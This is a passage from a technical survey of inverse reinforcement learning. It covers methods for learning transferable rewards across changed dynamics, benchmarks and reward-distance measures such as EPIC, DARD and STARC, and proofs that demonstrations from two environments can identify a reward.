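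A single encoder compresses states from both source environments into a shared abstract state, and a separate decoder for each environment reconstructs the original state. A discriminator compares the expert's abstract states with the learner's, and Gui and Doshi fit a reward on abstract states to its output. They then freeze the encoder and reward, and train a policy in a third environment without any demonstrations there. When they perturbed each part of the ant's state in turn, the abstract state was most sensitive to the torso's forward speed, as intended.

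For Half Cheetah, one demonstrator had a disabled rear leg, another had a disabled front leg, and the test runner was healthy. For Ant, the two demonstrators and two test agents each had a different pair of legs disabled. The three baselines were methods designed for varied dynamics, including AIRL-ME, which extends AIRL to several environments.

| Method | Half Cheetah, healthy | Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled |
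|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL-ME | 3,726 | 2,098 | 2,190 |
| RIME | 4,061 | 2,191 | 2,188 |
| I2L | 4,513 | 2,585 | 2,618 |
| TraIRL | 5,835 | 2,918 | 3,157 |
| Expert | 6,420 | 3,369 | 3,591 |

The second source environment was essential. A reward learned only from the runner with the disabled rear leg scored 4,867 on that runner and 533 on the one with the disabled front leg. A reward learned only from the front-leg runner scored 5,319 on that runner and 832 on the rear-leg one. Neither reward scored above 3,400 on the healthy runner. The reward learned from one body's demonstrations was specific to that body, even though the true reward had much the same form for all the runners.

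Good performance in the source environments did not predict good transfer. TraIRL's training penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output. With a penalty weight of 1, TraIRL scored above 4,600 in both source environments and 3,228 on the healthy runner. With a weight of 10, it scored about 4,400 in the source environments and 5,835 on the healthy runner. Tuning the weight on the source environments alone would have selected the value that transfers worse, and tuning it on the target requires the true reward.

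Gui and Doshi also prove a theorem about transfer. They define a reward as transferable if a policy trained on it *in the source environment* visits abstract states with nearly the same frequencies as the best policy in the target environment. This follows easily if the experts in the two environments visit similar abstract states and the learned policy matches the source expert. But the theorem does not bound the score the retraining test measures, that of a new policy trained in the target environment.

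In another experiment, TraIRL scored well only when its learned reward was combined with a part of the true objective supplied by hand. The demonstrations showed a robot arm feeding a disabled person, and the new task was to scratch the person's itch. When Gui and Doshi added a bonus for reaching the new task's goal, TraIRL scored −3.8, against −10.1 for the best baseline and −1.2 for the expert. Without the bonus, TraIRL scored −20.1, slightly worse than the same baseline's −19.6.

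### Separate codes for dynamics and goals

TraIRL assumes that the goal stays the same. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) lets both the dynamics and the goal vary. For example, the demonstrations might show one body running fast and another walking slowly, and the test would be to make the first body walk slowly. The demonstrations include that body and that goal, but never together.

ConTraIRL has one encoder for dynamics and another for goals. Training pulls together the dynamics codes of expert states that share the same dynamics and phase of the task, such as standing or running, whatever their goals. It does the same for the goal codes of expert states that share a goal and phase, whatever their dynamics. A state's reward is the similarity of its dynamics code to the average expert code for the required dynamics, plus the similarity of its goal code to the average expert code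 for the required goal, with both averages taken at the same phase.

The baselines were TraIRL and two imitation methods, SFM and PCIL. Across four simulated bodies, ConTraIRL reached between 93% and 97% of the expert's score on new combinations. SFM and PCIL reached 88% to 92%, and TraIRL 50% to 57%. When only the dynamics changed, TraIRL did as well as ConTraIRL, so the separate codes helped specifically with new combinations. The separation was incomplete, since a small classifier could still identify the goal from the dynamics code 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

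These scores come from an easier test than the one Fu and colleagues used. The environment supplies labels for the dynamics, the goal and the phase, and ConTraIRL trains on the target combination as well as the source combinations. It also receives some expert states from the target, normally 20% of one demonstration. On Half Cheetah, its score fell from 95% to 53% when Gui and colleagues halved that share, and to 4% when they removed the expert states entirely. Every baseline also scored 6% or less without these states. Gui and colleagues say transfer with no expert data from the target is outside the scope of their work.

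### Other kinds of feedback

Demonstrations give little information about states that the expert avoids. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines four kinds of feedback on the same task: demonstrations, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, ratings, and stops, where a supervisor interrupts an agent that is doing badly. Each kind has a formula for how likely the feedback would be under a given reward. A neural network learns a single reward that makes all the feedback likely, along with an estimate of uncertainty for each state and action. With this method, nobody has to set the relative weights of the different kinds of feedback by hand.

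Combining kinds of feedback made up for the weaknesses of individual kinds. In a grid with traps, using demonstrations alone gave a score of 46.5, and using all four kinds together gave 95.3, on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. However, the combination also had more data in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback fixed, using a single informative kind often worked better in the grids than using several.

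To test transfer, they froze the learned rewards and retrained policies under altered dynamics. They made the actions in two grids increasingly random, changed the relative lengths of a swinging pendulum's two links, and gave a simulated lunar lander stronger gravity and wind. All the feedback was simulated, and the baseline was a policy that copied the demonstrations. In the grids and with the pendulum, scores fell more slowly for the combined reward than for the copied policy and most rewards learned from a single kind of feedback. With the lander, the combined reward again held up much better than the copied policy, but a reward learned from demonstrations alone did at least as well. The pendulum and lander rewards depended on actions as well as states, so Fu and colleagues' theorem does not cover them and the evidence for their transfer is only experimental.

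Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback from one environment can fail to identify the correct reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps on mud or distance from a goal. If every route in an environment crosses the same stretch of mud, comparing routes cannot show how bad mud is, so any weight on mud would fit unlimited feedback of any kind from that environment. They prove that whenever a second environment contains differences between routes that the first cannot produce, some wrong reward fits all the feedback from the first and fails in the second.

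Their remedy uses a teacher who knows the true reward and wants to convey it with little feedback. The teacher lists every constraint on the weights that feedback in the training environments could provide. An algorithm called HSCOT repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, then picks individual pieces of feedback the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested this on 50 small gridworlds and 50 layouts with lava, and held out 10 of each. A learner inferred a reward from the chosen feedback, and the researchers measured how much true reward its policies lost in the held-out environments. With every kind of feedback, HSCOT's loss was zero in the gridworlds and close to zero in the lava layouts. Choosing the same amount of feedback at random still led to clear losses. HSCOT needed an average of only 4.3 gridworlds when teaching by demonstration and 12 lava layouts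 when teaching by stops.

The new layouts came from the same generator as the training layouts, a milder change than losing a leg, and the feedback contained no errors. The method also can't help an observer who doesn't know the reward, because they can't work out in advance which constraints the feedback will provide.

### Reading a failed test

A low score after retraining does not necessarily mean that the inferred reward is wrong. Researchers can check by training on the true reward in the changed environment with the same algorithm. Fu and colleagues did this with the ant, and the score of 315.5 shows that an ant without working front legs can still run and that the algorithm can learn how. If training on the true reward also fails, the test cannot show whether the inferred reward is wrong. In Baur and colleagues' grids, when the environment replaces the chosen action with another one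 80% of the time, all five possible actions become equally likely whatever the agent chooses, and every reward, including the true one, scores 0.

Another check is to train a new policy on the inferred reward in the original environment. If the policy can't learn there either, the change of dynamics is not the cause of the failure. This can happen with adversarial training, where the reward only has to improve the current policy. Fu and colleagues warn that the reward can lose the information that guided earlier, weaker policies, so the final reward is often hard to optimise from scratch. They reduced the problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

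One can distinguish a wrong reward from a weak optimiser by taking the policy trained on the true reward in the new environment and scoring it with the inferred reward. If it scores higher than the policy trained on the inferred reward, the optimiser missed a better solution. If it scores lower, the inferred reward ranks the wrong behaviour above the right one. The walker's shaped table is an example of the second case, since better optimisation after the rerouting would only make the agent turn left more reliably.

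A reward model can also fail because its training did not cover the relevant states. Gui and Doshi produced such a case by disabling leg 0 of the ant in both source environments and then testing an ant on which only leg 0 worked. TraIRL scored 152, the baselines between 131 and 169, and the expert 1,655. Gui and Doshi then kept the reward on abstract states fixed and trained a new encoder using one demonstration from the one-legged ant. The score rose to 1,397, so most of the failure came from how the old encoder translated unfamiliar states. But this fix required an expert demonstration in the new environment, which a transferable reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

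## Benchmarks and distances for learned rewards (2020 to 2026)

When researchers each choose their own changes to the environment or the agent, such as moving a wall, disabling a leg or strengthening the wind, their scores are hard to compare because the changes test different things. From 2020 on, several groups built common ways to measure whether a method had captured the demonstrator's objective. Some of these measures change one property of the environment at a time, while others compare the learned reward directly with the true one, without training a policy. The measures often give conflicting results.

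### Changing one property at a time

*The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) presents eight tasks for a simulated robot that pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. The tasks include driving into a marked region, lining up all the blocks, sorting them by shape, and finding a duplicate of a given block. All the demonstrations of a task start from the same arrangement, and each test variant randomises one property, such as the colours of the blocks or the friction of the floor. Scores run from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect demonstrator.

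The benchmark is fair only if the demonstrations make the goal clear, so Toyer and colleagues left out changes that would make the goal ambiguous. In one task, the demonstrator pushes a block from the bottom right corner to the top left. The block always starts near the bottom right, because if it started somewhere else, nobody could tell from the demonstrations whether it belonged in the top left corner or on the opposite side from where it started.

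They tested behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrated action in each situation, and GAIL, the adversarial imitation method. Each policy learned from ten demonstrations of a task. These are the average scores over the tasks to which each change applies:

| What changed | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.61 | 0.70 |
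| Positions, by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Shapes of blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colours | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Whole layout | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Number of blocks, with their colours, shapes and positions | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Both methods would have passed a benchmark that made only small changes to the dynamics. Most policies failed when the layout changed, and some made the same movement wherever the objects were. When colours changed, some robots froze or drove the wrong way. A robot that freezes is incompetent but may not have a wrong goal, and the score does not distinguish incompetence from a wrong goal.

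The ranking of methods also depended on what changed in the environment. In the task of driving into a region, GAIL scored 0.71 on new layouts when its camera followed the robot, and 0.08 when the camera showed a fixed view of the workspace. On new colours, it scored 0.95 with the fixed view and 0.40 with the camera that followed the robot. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in published benchmarks and their own gridworlds, where no single method did best for every part of the environment that changed. They want researchers who claim a method is robust to state which changes they tested.

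### Diagnostic tasks and inspection

A low MAGICAL score can have many causes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses very small tasks that each isolate one possible fault. In one of them, the expert starts at the root of a branching tree and always heads for the best leaf. The learner starts on the other branch, where it can reach only leaves the expert never visited. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal which of these leaves is better, though comparisons between them can. Freire and colleagues also found that the performance of common methods depended heavily on implementation details.

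The same tasks are part of *seals*, a suite from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The suite also adapts popular benchmarks to remove accidental clues about the reward. For example, in many simulated robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over. A learned reward that is always positive teaches the robot to stay upright, even if the reward contains nothing about the task. Fixed-length episodes remove this clue, and MAGICAL uses them for the same reason.

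Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, inspected learned rewards directly using saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. The rewards often relied on incidental features of their environment. A good score in that environment would not reveal this, because those features still coincide with the goal there. But the maps often highlighted irrelevant changes in the reward, so this kind of inspection was not a reliable check either.

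### Removing the shaping, then correlating

When the true reward is known, as in a simulation, researchers can compare it with the learned reward directly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* because a wrong reward can pass a retraining test, and a correct one can fail if the optimiser is weak.

Their measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It ignores potential shaping and scale, neither of which affects the best policy. The first step removes the shaping. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random next state, and let $\bar R$ be the average over all starting states as well. Replace the reward of each step with

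$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \bar R(s') - \bar R(s) - \gamma \bar R$$

Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both the reward of every step out of s and $\bar R(s)$ by 1, so the two effects cancel. The potential of s′ cancels similarly, and the last term removes any constant.

The second step takes a sample of steps, called the coverage distribution, and normalises each reward over it by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. The third step correlates the two normalised rewards. If the correlation is ρ, the distance is

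$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

The walker at the fork makes a small example. The true reward is 1 for turning right, γ is 0.9, and the shaping puts a potential of 2 on village x. Let all three states, both actions and all three next states be equally likely. Under the true reward, the average is 0.5 for steps from the fork, 0 for steps from either village, and 1/6 overall. Turning right to y therefore becomes 1 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The same calculation for the other rewards gives:

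| Step from the fork | True reward | Shaped, written on (s, a, s′) | Shaped, stored as a table r(s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to x, original | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Left to x, shaping removed | −0.65 | −0.65 | −0.14 |
| Right to y, original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right to y, shaping removed | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.76 |

After the shaping is removed, the first two rewards agree on all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, so their distance is 0. The stored table's correlation with the true reward is only 0.28, and its distance is 0.60. This table sends a newly trained walker the wrong way after the paths are rerouted.

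With a potential of 0.5 instead of 2, the stored table gets a perfect score on that retraining test. Its EPIC distance is still 0.24, which correctly indicates a problem. If the left-hand path looped back to the fork, the table would give a reward of 0.45 per lap, or a discounted total of 4.5 over endless laps. Turning right would be worth at most 1, so the walker would keep looping and never reach the river.

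(The calculation is simpler for a reward that depends only on the next state. Removing the shaping then subtracts a constant, so one can correlate the original numbers. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text.)

### What EPIC predicts in a new maze

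Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, meaning the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead. The regret is at most

$$16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1} D$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. K is the largest factor by which the best policies take some step more often than it appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics, provided the distribution covers the steps that occur there. It is very loose, however. For the walker's stored table it comes to over 700, although no environment with these states could pay more than 10. The bound's value is that it shrinks to zero as the distance does.

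To see whether the distance is useful in practice, Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in the point maze from the adversarial IRL experiments. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The distances here use steps from a policy that acts at random:

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance | Return in the original maze | Return in the new maze |
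|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on labelled rewards | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built by hand | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small EPIC distance predicted a good return in the new maze, which supports EPIC as a predictor. But the return in the original maze separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that EPIC beats the old method of training a policy. It also covers only one pair of mazes.

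Adversarial IRL trained policies alongside its rewards, and these policies did well in the original maze, with returns of about −5. New policies trained on the same rewards failed in that maze, which fits Fu and colleagues' warning that such rewards are often hard to optimise from scratch.

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. Random policies rarely reach the false goal and experts almost never do, so Mirage looks excellent on samples from either. When Gleave and colleagues mixed random and expert behaviour, more of the sample came from around the false goal, and the distance between Mirage and the true reward rose from 0.02 to 0.40. They knew where the false goal was because they had put it there, but an evaluator with a real learned reward has to guess which steps to sample.

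### Bringing the dynamics back

EPIC can make predictions about any dynamics because it pairs states at random, even when one can't follow the other. This random pairing is a weakness when the reward is learned. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Real movements include no such step, so a network trained on them gives it a more or less arbitrary reward.

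The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) follows the same procedure as EPIC, except that it draws next states from a model of the environment's dynamics when it averages rewards to remove shaping. Most of the transitions it evaluates are therefore possible, or nearly so.

On a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on a reward fitted to labels had a return of 82.3, almost the same as with the true reward, while one trained on a reward fitted to comparisons reached only 32.8. EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order, with distances of 0.18 and 0.17. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.05 and 0.06, but that gap is small for such a large difference in return.

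DARD did badly in the point maze because neighbouring steps there have almost the same reward, so the comparison magnified small errors in the learned reward. A reward with an EPIC distance of 0.015 had a DARD distance of 0.195. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times as long, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

The drawback of using the dynamics is that DARD assumes they will stay much the same. Wulfe and colleagues scored their policies in the same environments where they had learned the rewards, so their results do not show how well DARD predicts returns after the dynamics change.

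### A guarantee for one environment at a time

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, wanted a distance with a guarantee in both directions. STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that all work the same way. They remove the shaping and also any differences between rewards that average out over the next states. They then divide each reward by its size and measure how far apart the results are. One way to do the first part is to replace the reward of each action with

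$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

which is the action's advantage under some fixed policy π, such as acting at random. The calculation needs the dynamics T, or at least samples from them.

A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Write $J_1$ for the value of a policy under the true reward, and suppose that the learned reward rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then changing from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

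$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)\, d$$

where d is the distance and U is the same for all rewards. This holds for any two policies, so it also covers an optimiser that stops halfway. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound too: if d is large, there is always some pair of policies for which following the learned reward loses a lot. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

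They also prove that EPIC has no such guarantee in any environment. EPIC's own bound is proportional to the magnitude of the true reward, which can be large even where the best policy does little better than the worst. In that case, the bound allows a loss as large as the entire gap between the best and worst policies.

The two kinds of distance lead to different conclusions about the walker's rewards. STARC distances range from 0 to 2 here because the same norm normalizes the rewards and measures the difference between them.

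| Reward compared with the true one | EPIC | STARC, old fork | STARC, rerouted fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped, written on (s, a, s′), potential 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored as a table, potential 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| Stored as a table, potential 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

At the old fork, both tables rank the policies correctly, and STARC treats them as perfect. After the rerouting, the table with a potential of 2 ranks every policy in exactly the wrong order. An evaluator who wants to know about a new environment has to use the new dynamics, as Skalse and colleagues recommend. EPIC gives a warning without knowing what will change, but the warning applies equally to changes that will never happen. (How different two environments are is a separate quantity, which later work measures by the principal angles between their dynamics.)

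Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance. The choice of norm could matter more than the choice of method. With one pair of norms, EPIC's way of removing shaping led to a correlation of only 0.052. The experiment measured regret in the same environment whose dynamics were used to compute the distances, so these correlations don't directly measure transfer.

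STARC distances are also hard to estimate outside small environments. For a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, but an evaluator could not have told from the 0.90 that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

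### A driving test for agents

All these distances require being able to evaluate both reward functions. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a test that also works when an evaluator can only ask an agent what it would do. They compare it to a driving test. It consists of a short set of situations chosen so that only an agent aligned with the tester would pass.

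When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each situation constrains the weights, as each piece of feedback does for Larian and colleagues' teacher. The tester drops situations that add no new constraint, keeping a small set that imposes the same constraints. For agents that always act optimally, Brown and colleagues show how to verify alignment exactly. They also give conditions under which a fixed number of questions is enough for an infinite set of environments. For less ideal cases, they suggest rules of thumb, such as asking about states where a wrong action would be especially harmful.

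The saving comes from knowing the right reward in advance. The tester only has to check whether the agent's reward is close enough to it, while an observer doing IRL has to search among all possible rewards. The exact test also relies on the agent having a reward of the assumed form. An agent that had only memorised the right action in each test situation would pass too.

### Three measures on Arctic shipping routes

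Researchers who learn rewards from human experts have no true reward to compare the results with. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Does Latent Context Help?*, which studies 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, treated each voyage as a series of moves between neighbouring cells, and inferred rewards from features such as ice, waves and the distance to the destination.

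Their three main models were a linear reward shared by all ships, a nonlinear shared reward learned by a version of adversarial IRL, and a nonlinear reward adjusted to each ship. They also ran the original code for the ship-specific method. Three measures gave three different rankings:

| Reward | Typical probability given to a ship's actual move | Greatest gap between predicted and real routes | New agents that reach the destination |
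|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared | 0.17 | 46 km | 18% |
| Nonlinear, shared | 0.23 | 947 km | 59% |
| Nonlinear, per ship | 0.20 | 1,030 km | 59% |
| Per ship, original code | 0.28 | 177 km | 35% |

Choosing at random among the legal moves would give a probability of 0.15 in the first column and a success rate of 9% in the last.

The linear reward predicted single moves worst but produced the most realistic routes, although these followed the right corridor without ever stopping at the destination. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained a new agent on this reward, the agent's success rate rose to 38% and then fell to 18%, because it learned to collect more reward by staying in high-reward cells. The nonlinear rewards predicted moves better, and agents trained on them succeeded more often, but the routes planned from them were 12 to 14 times too long.

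The original code predicted best of the four, but its success rate varied greatly between training runs. The best predictor overall was a sequence model with a typical probability of 0.44, but it imitates the ships' moves and contains no reward to retrain on. The state-only reward from Fu and colleagues' original adversarial IRL had the highest success rate, 81%.

The policy trained alongside the ship-specific reward reached its destination on only 4% of voyages, while new agents trained on the finished reward did so on 59%. This is the reverse of what Gleave and colleagues saw in the maze. The original policy's performance is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reward, whether the policy does well or badly.

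The test of new agents used voyages by ships that were not in the training data, but the map and the effects of each move stayed the same. It therefore measures whether a reward can train a new agent, but not whether the reward still works when the dynamics change. Because the captains' true reward is unknown, the test counts only arrivals, so an agent that reached its destination through the thickest ice would count as a success.

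## Two environments can be enough (2021 to 2023)

When nobody knows the true reward, as with the Arctic captains, researchers can't measure how far a learned reward is from it, but they can sometimes prove that the observed behaviour fits only one reward. Amin and Singh gave such a proof, but it requires an experimenter who can build many environments. Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough, without special design, if the expert is entropy-regularised.

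### Every reward that fits one expert

Let λ be the weight that an entropy-regularised expert gives to its bonus for randomness, and let v(s) be the value of state s to this expert, including that bonus. The expert then takes action a with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') - v(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

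$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy π and the dynamics T by counting, but cannot see v. Cao and colleagues prove that v is completely free. Pick any number for each state, and the formula gives a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and has exactly those values. Every reward that fits the policy has this form. (They note that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published a similar result in economics in 2002.)

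Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With |S| states and |A| actions, |S| × |A| rewards are unknown. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one per state. The terms with v are potential shaping with v = −Φ.

A mouse is in a cage with two compartments, one empty and one with cheese. At each step it can stay where it is or push the door between them, which always opens. Its only reward is 1 for each step it starts in the cheese compartment. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the mouse pushes the door 71.1% of the time when it is in the empty compartment and 28.9% of the time when it is in the one with cheese.

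If an observer sets v to 0 in both compartments, the formula gives a reward of −0.34 for pushing the door in the empty compartment or staying with the cheese, and −1.24 for the other two choices. A mouse with this reward likes the act of pushing the door when there is no cheese around, and doesn't care where it ends up. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods based on maximum entropy implicitly set v to 0, and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

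### Adding a second environment

Suppose the door starts to stick and opens only one time in ten. The two candidate rewards now predict different behaviour in the empty compartment:

| Door | Mouse that likes cheese | Mouse that likes pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens | pushes 71.1% of the time | pushes 71.1% of the time |
| Opens one time in ten | pushes 61.6% of the time | pushes 71.1% of the time |

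Cao and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of candidates. The reward is the same in both environments, so the formula must give the same answer in both. For every state and action,

$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\, v_1(s') = \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\, v_2(s')$$

The policies, dynamics and discount factors are known, so the unknowns are the values $v_1$ and $v_2$. This gives |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns.

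For the mouse, let $D_1$ be how much more the cheese compartment is worth than the empty one when the door works, and $D_2$ the same difference when it sticks. Comparing the equations for staying in each compartment gives $0.1\,(D_1 - D_2) = -0.426$. Comparing pushing with staying in the empty compartment gives $0.9\,D_1 - 0.09\,D_2 = 0.426$, so $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 5.26$. The difference is larger with the sticking door because a mouse in the empty compartment takes longer to get back to the cheese. Putting $D_1 = 1$ into the formula gives a reward that is 1 higher in the cheese compartment, with nothing extra for pushing, which is the true reward up to a constant.

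The equation for pushing the door in the cheese compartment is left over. If the mouse's behaviour did not satisfy it, no single reward could explain both policies. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, therefore, either no reward fits both experts or exactly one does, up to a constant.

Amin and Singh could identify a reward only up to scale and shift. Here the behaviour also determines the scale, because the mouse weighs the reward against the bonus for randomness. If the mouse liked cheese twice as much, its choices would be less random. This requires knowing λ, since doubling both λ and the reward doesn't change the behaviour.

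### When two environments differ enough

The theorem requires the two environments to be *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

$$w_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\, w_1(s') = w_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\, w_2(s')$$

can hold for all states and actions only if $w_1$ or $w_2$ is the same in every state. Each side of the equation is a piece of potential shaping. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in these terms: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

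Rolland and colleagues pointed out that this definition is hard to check, and that Cao and colleagues had not checked it in their own experiments. They replaced it with an equivalent test that a computer can run. Write I for the identity matrix and $T^i_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a in environment i, and stack the equations for all the actions:

$$M_{12} = \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix}$$

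The rank of this matrix is the number of independent equations. There are 2|S| unknown values, and one degree of freedom always remains because adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour. The observer can therefore identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank} M_{12} = 2|S| - 1$$

For the mouse, the columns stand for the empty and cheese compartments with the working door, then the same two with the sticking door. The rows stand for staying in each compartment and then pushing in each:

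$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.1 \\ 1 & -0.9 & 0.19 & -0.09 \\ -0.9 & 1 & -0.09 & 0.19 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, which equals the 2 × 2 − 1 that the test requires.

A change of environment helps only if it changes what the expert's actions can achieve. Suppose a moving floor replaces the door and carries the mouse to one compartment or the other, whatever the mouse does. The floor takes it to the cheese 25% of the time in the first environment and 75% of the time in the second. The rows for pushing are now identical to the rows for staying, so the rank is only 2. The mouse chooses at random in both environments, and the observer learns nothing about whether it likes cheese.

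The test extends to any number of experts. With three, the matrix gains |S| columns for the third expert's values, and the required rank becomes 3|S| − 1. But the test assumes exact knowledge of policies and dynamics, and a pair of environments can pass so narrowly that small errors in the data still make the recovered reward badly wrong.

### The same environment with a different discount factor

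Two environments can also be enough when their dynamics are identical, if the experts discount the future differently. Cao and colleagues tried this with 10 states, five actions and randomly generated rewards and dynamics. They first fitted rewards to one expert's policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy of a second expert with a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than with one expert.

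They also studied linear-quadratic problems, in which actions shift a one-dimensional state and the reward is a quadratic function of state and action. Two different discount factors are always enough for these problems, but not in general. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for when varying only the discount factor works. The test subtracts the transition matrix of every other action from that of one chosen action and stacks the differences into a tall matrix. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank |S| − 1. The cage with the working door passes because its matrix has rank 1. In the empty compartment, a less patient mouse with a discount factor of 0.5 would push the door 62% of the time instead of 71%, and this difference is enough to identify the reward. The moving floor fails again because its two actions have the same effects, so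 its matrix contains only zeros.

Outside a simulation, it may be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience, and the observer would also have to know both discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest a more practical source of variation, a single expert who adapts as the environment changes. They consider this especially relevant in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

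### When one environment is enough

One environment can be enough if the expert is working to a deadline. The expert plans less far ahead as the deadline approaches, so its policy changes over time and gives more equations for the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for entropy-regularised experts and actions with deterministic outcomes.

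Kim and colleagues assume that the expert can get from any state and action to any other. If the deadline is far enough away, an observer can then identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the environment is *aperiodic*, meaning that no number greater than one divides the length of every loop. A chessboard on which a piece must move one square at a time, and never diagonally, is periodic because every loop has an even length. Raising the reward on white squares and lowering it suitably on black ones shifts the total reward equally for all routes of the same length from the same start, so an observer can't detect the change. Letting the piece stay put on even one square makes the board aperiodic. For a neuroscientist trying to infer a mouse's goals, they therefore recommend a maze in which the mouse can stand still. They also give a fast algorithm that checks for periodicity.

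Their result doesn't hold in all environments with random outcomes. If every action leads to a uniformly random state, the expert behaves the same whether or not one state has a higher reward than the others. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random outcomes where the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

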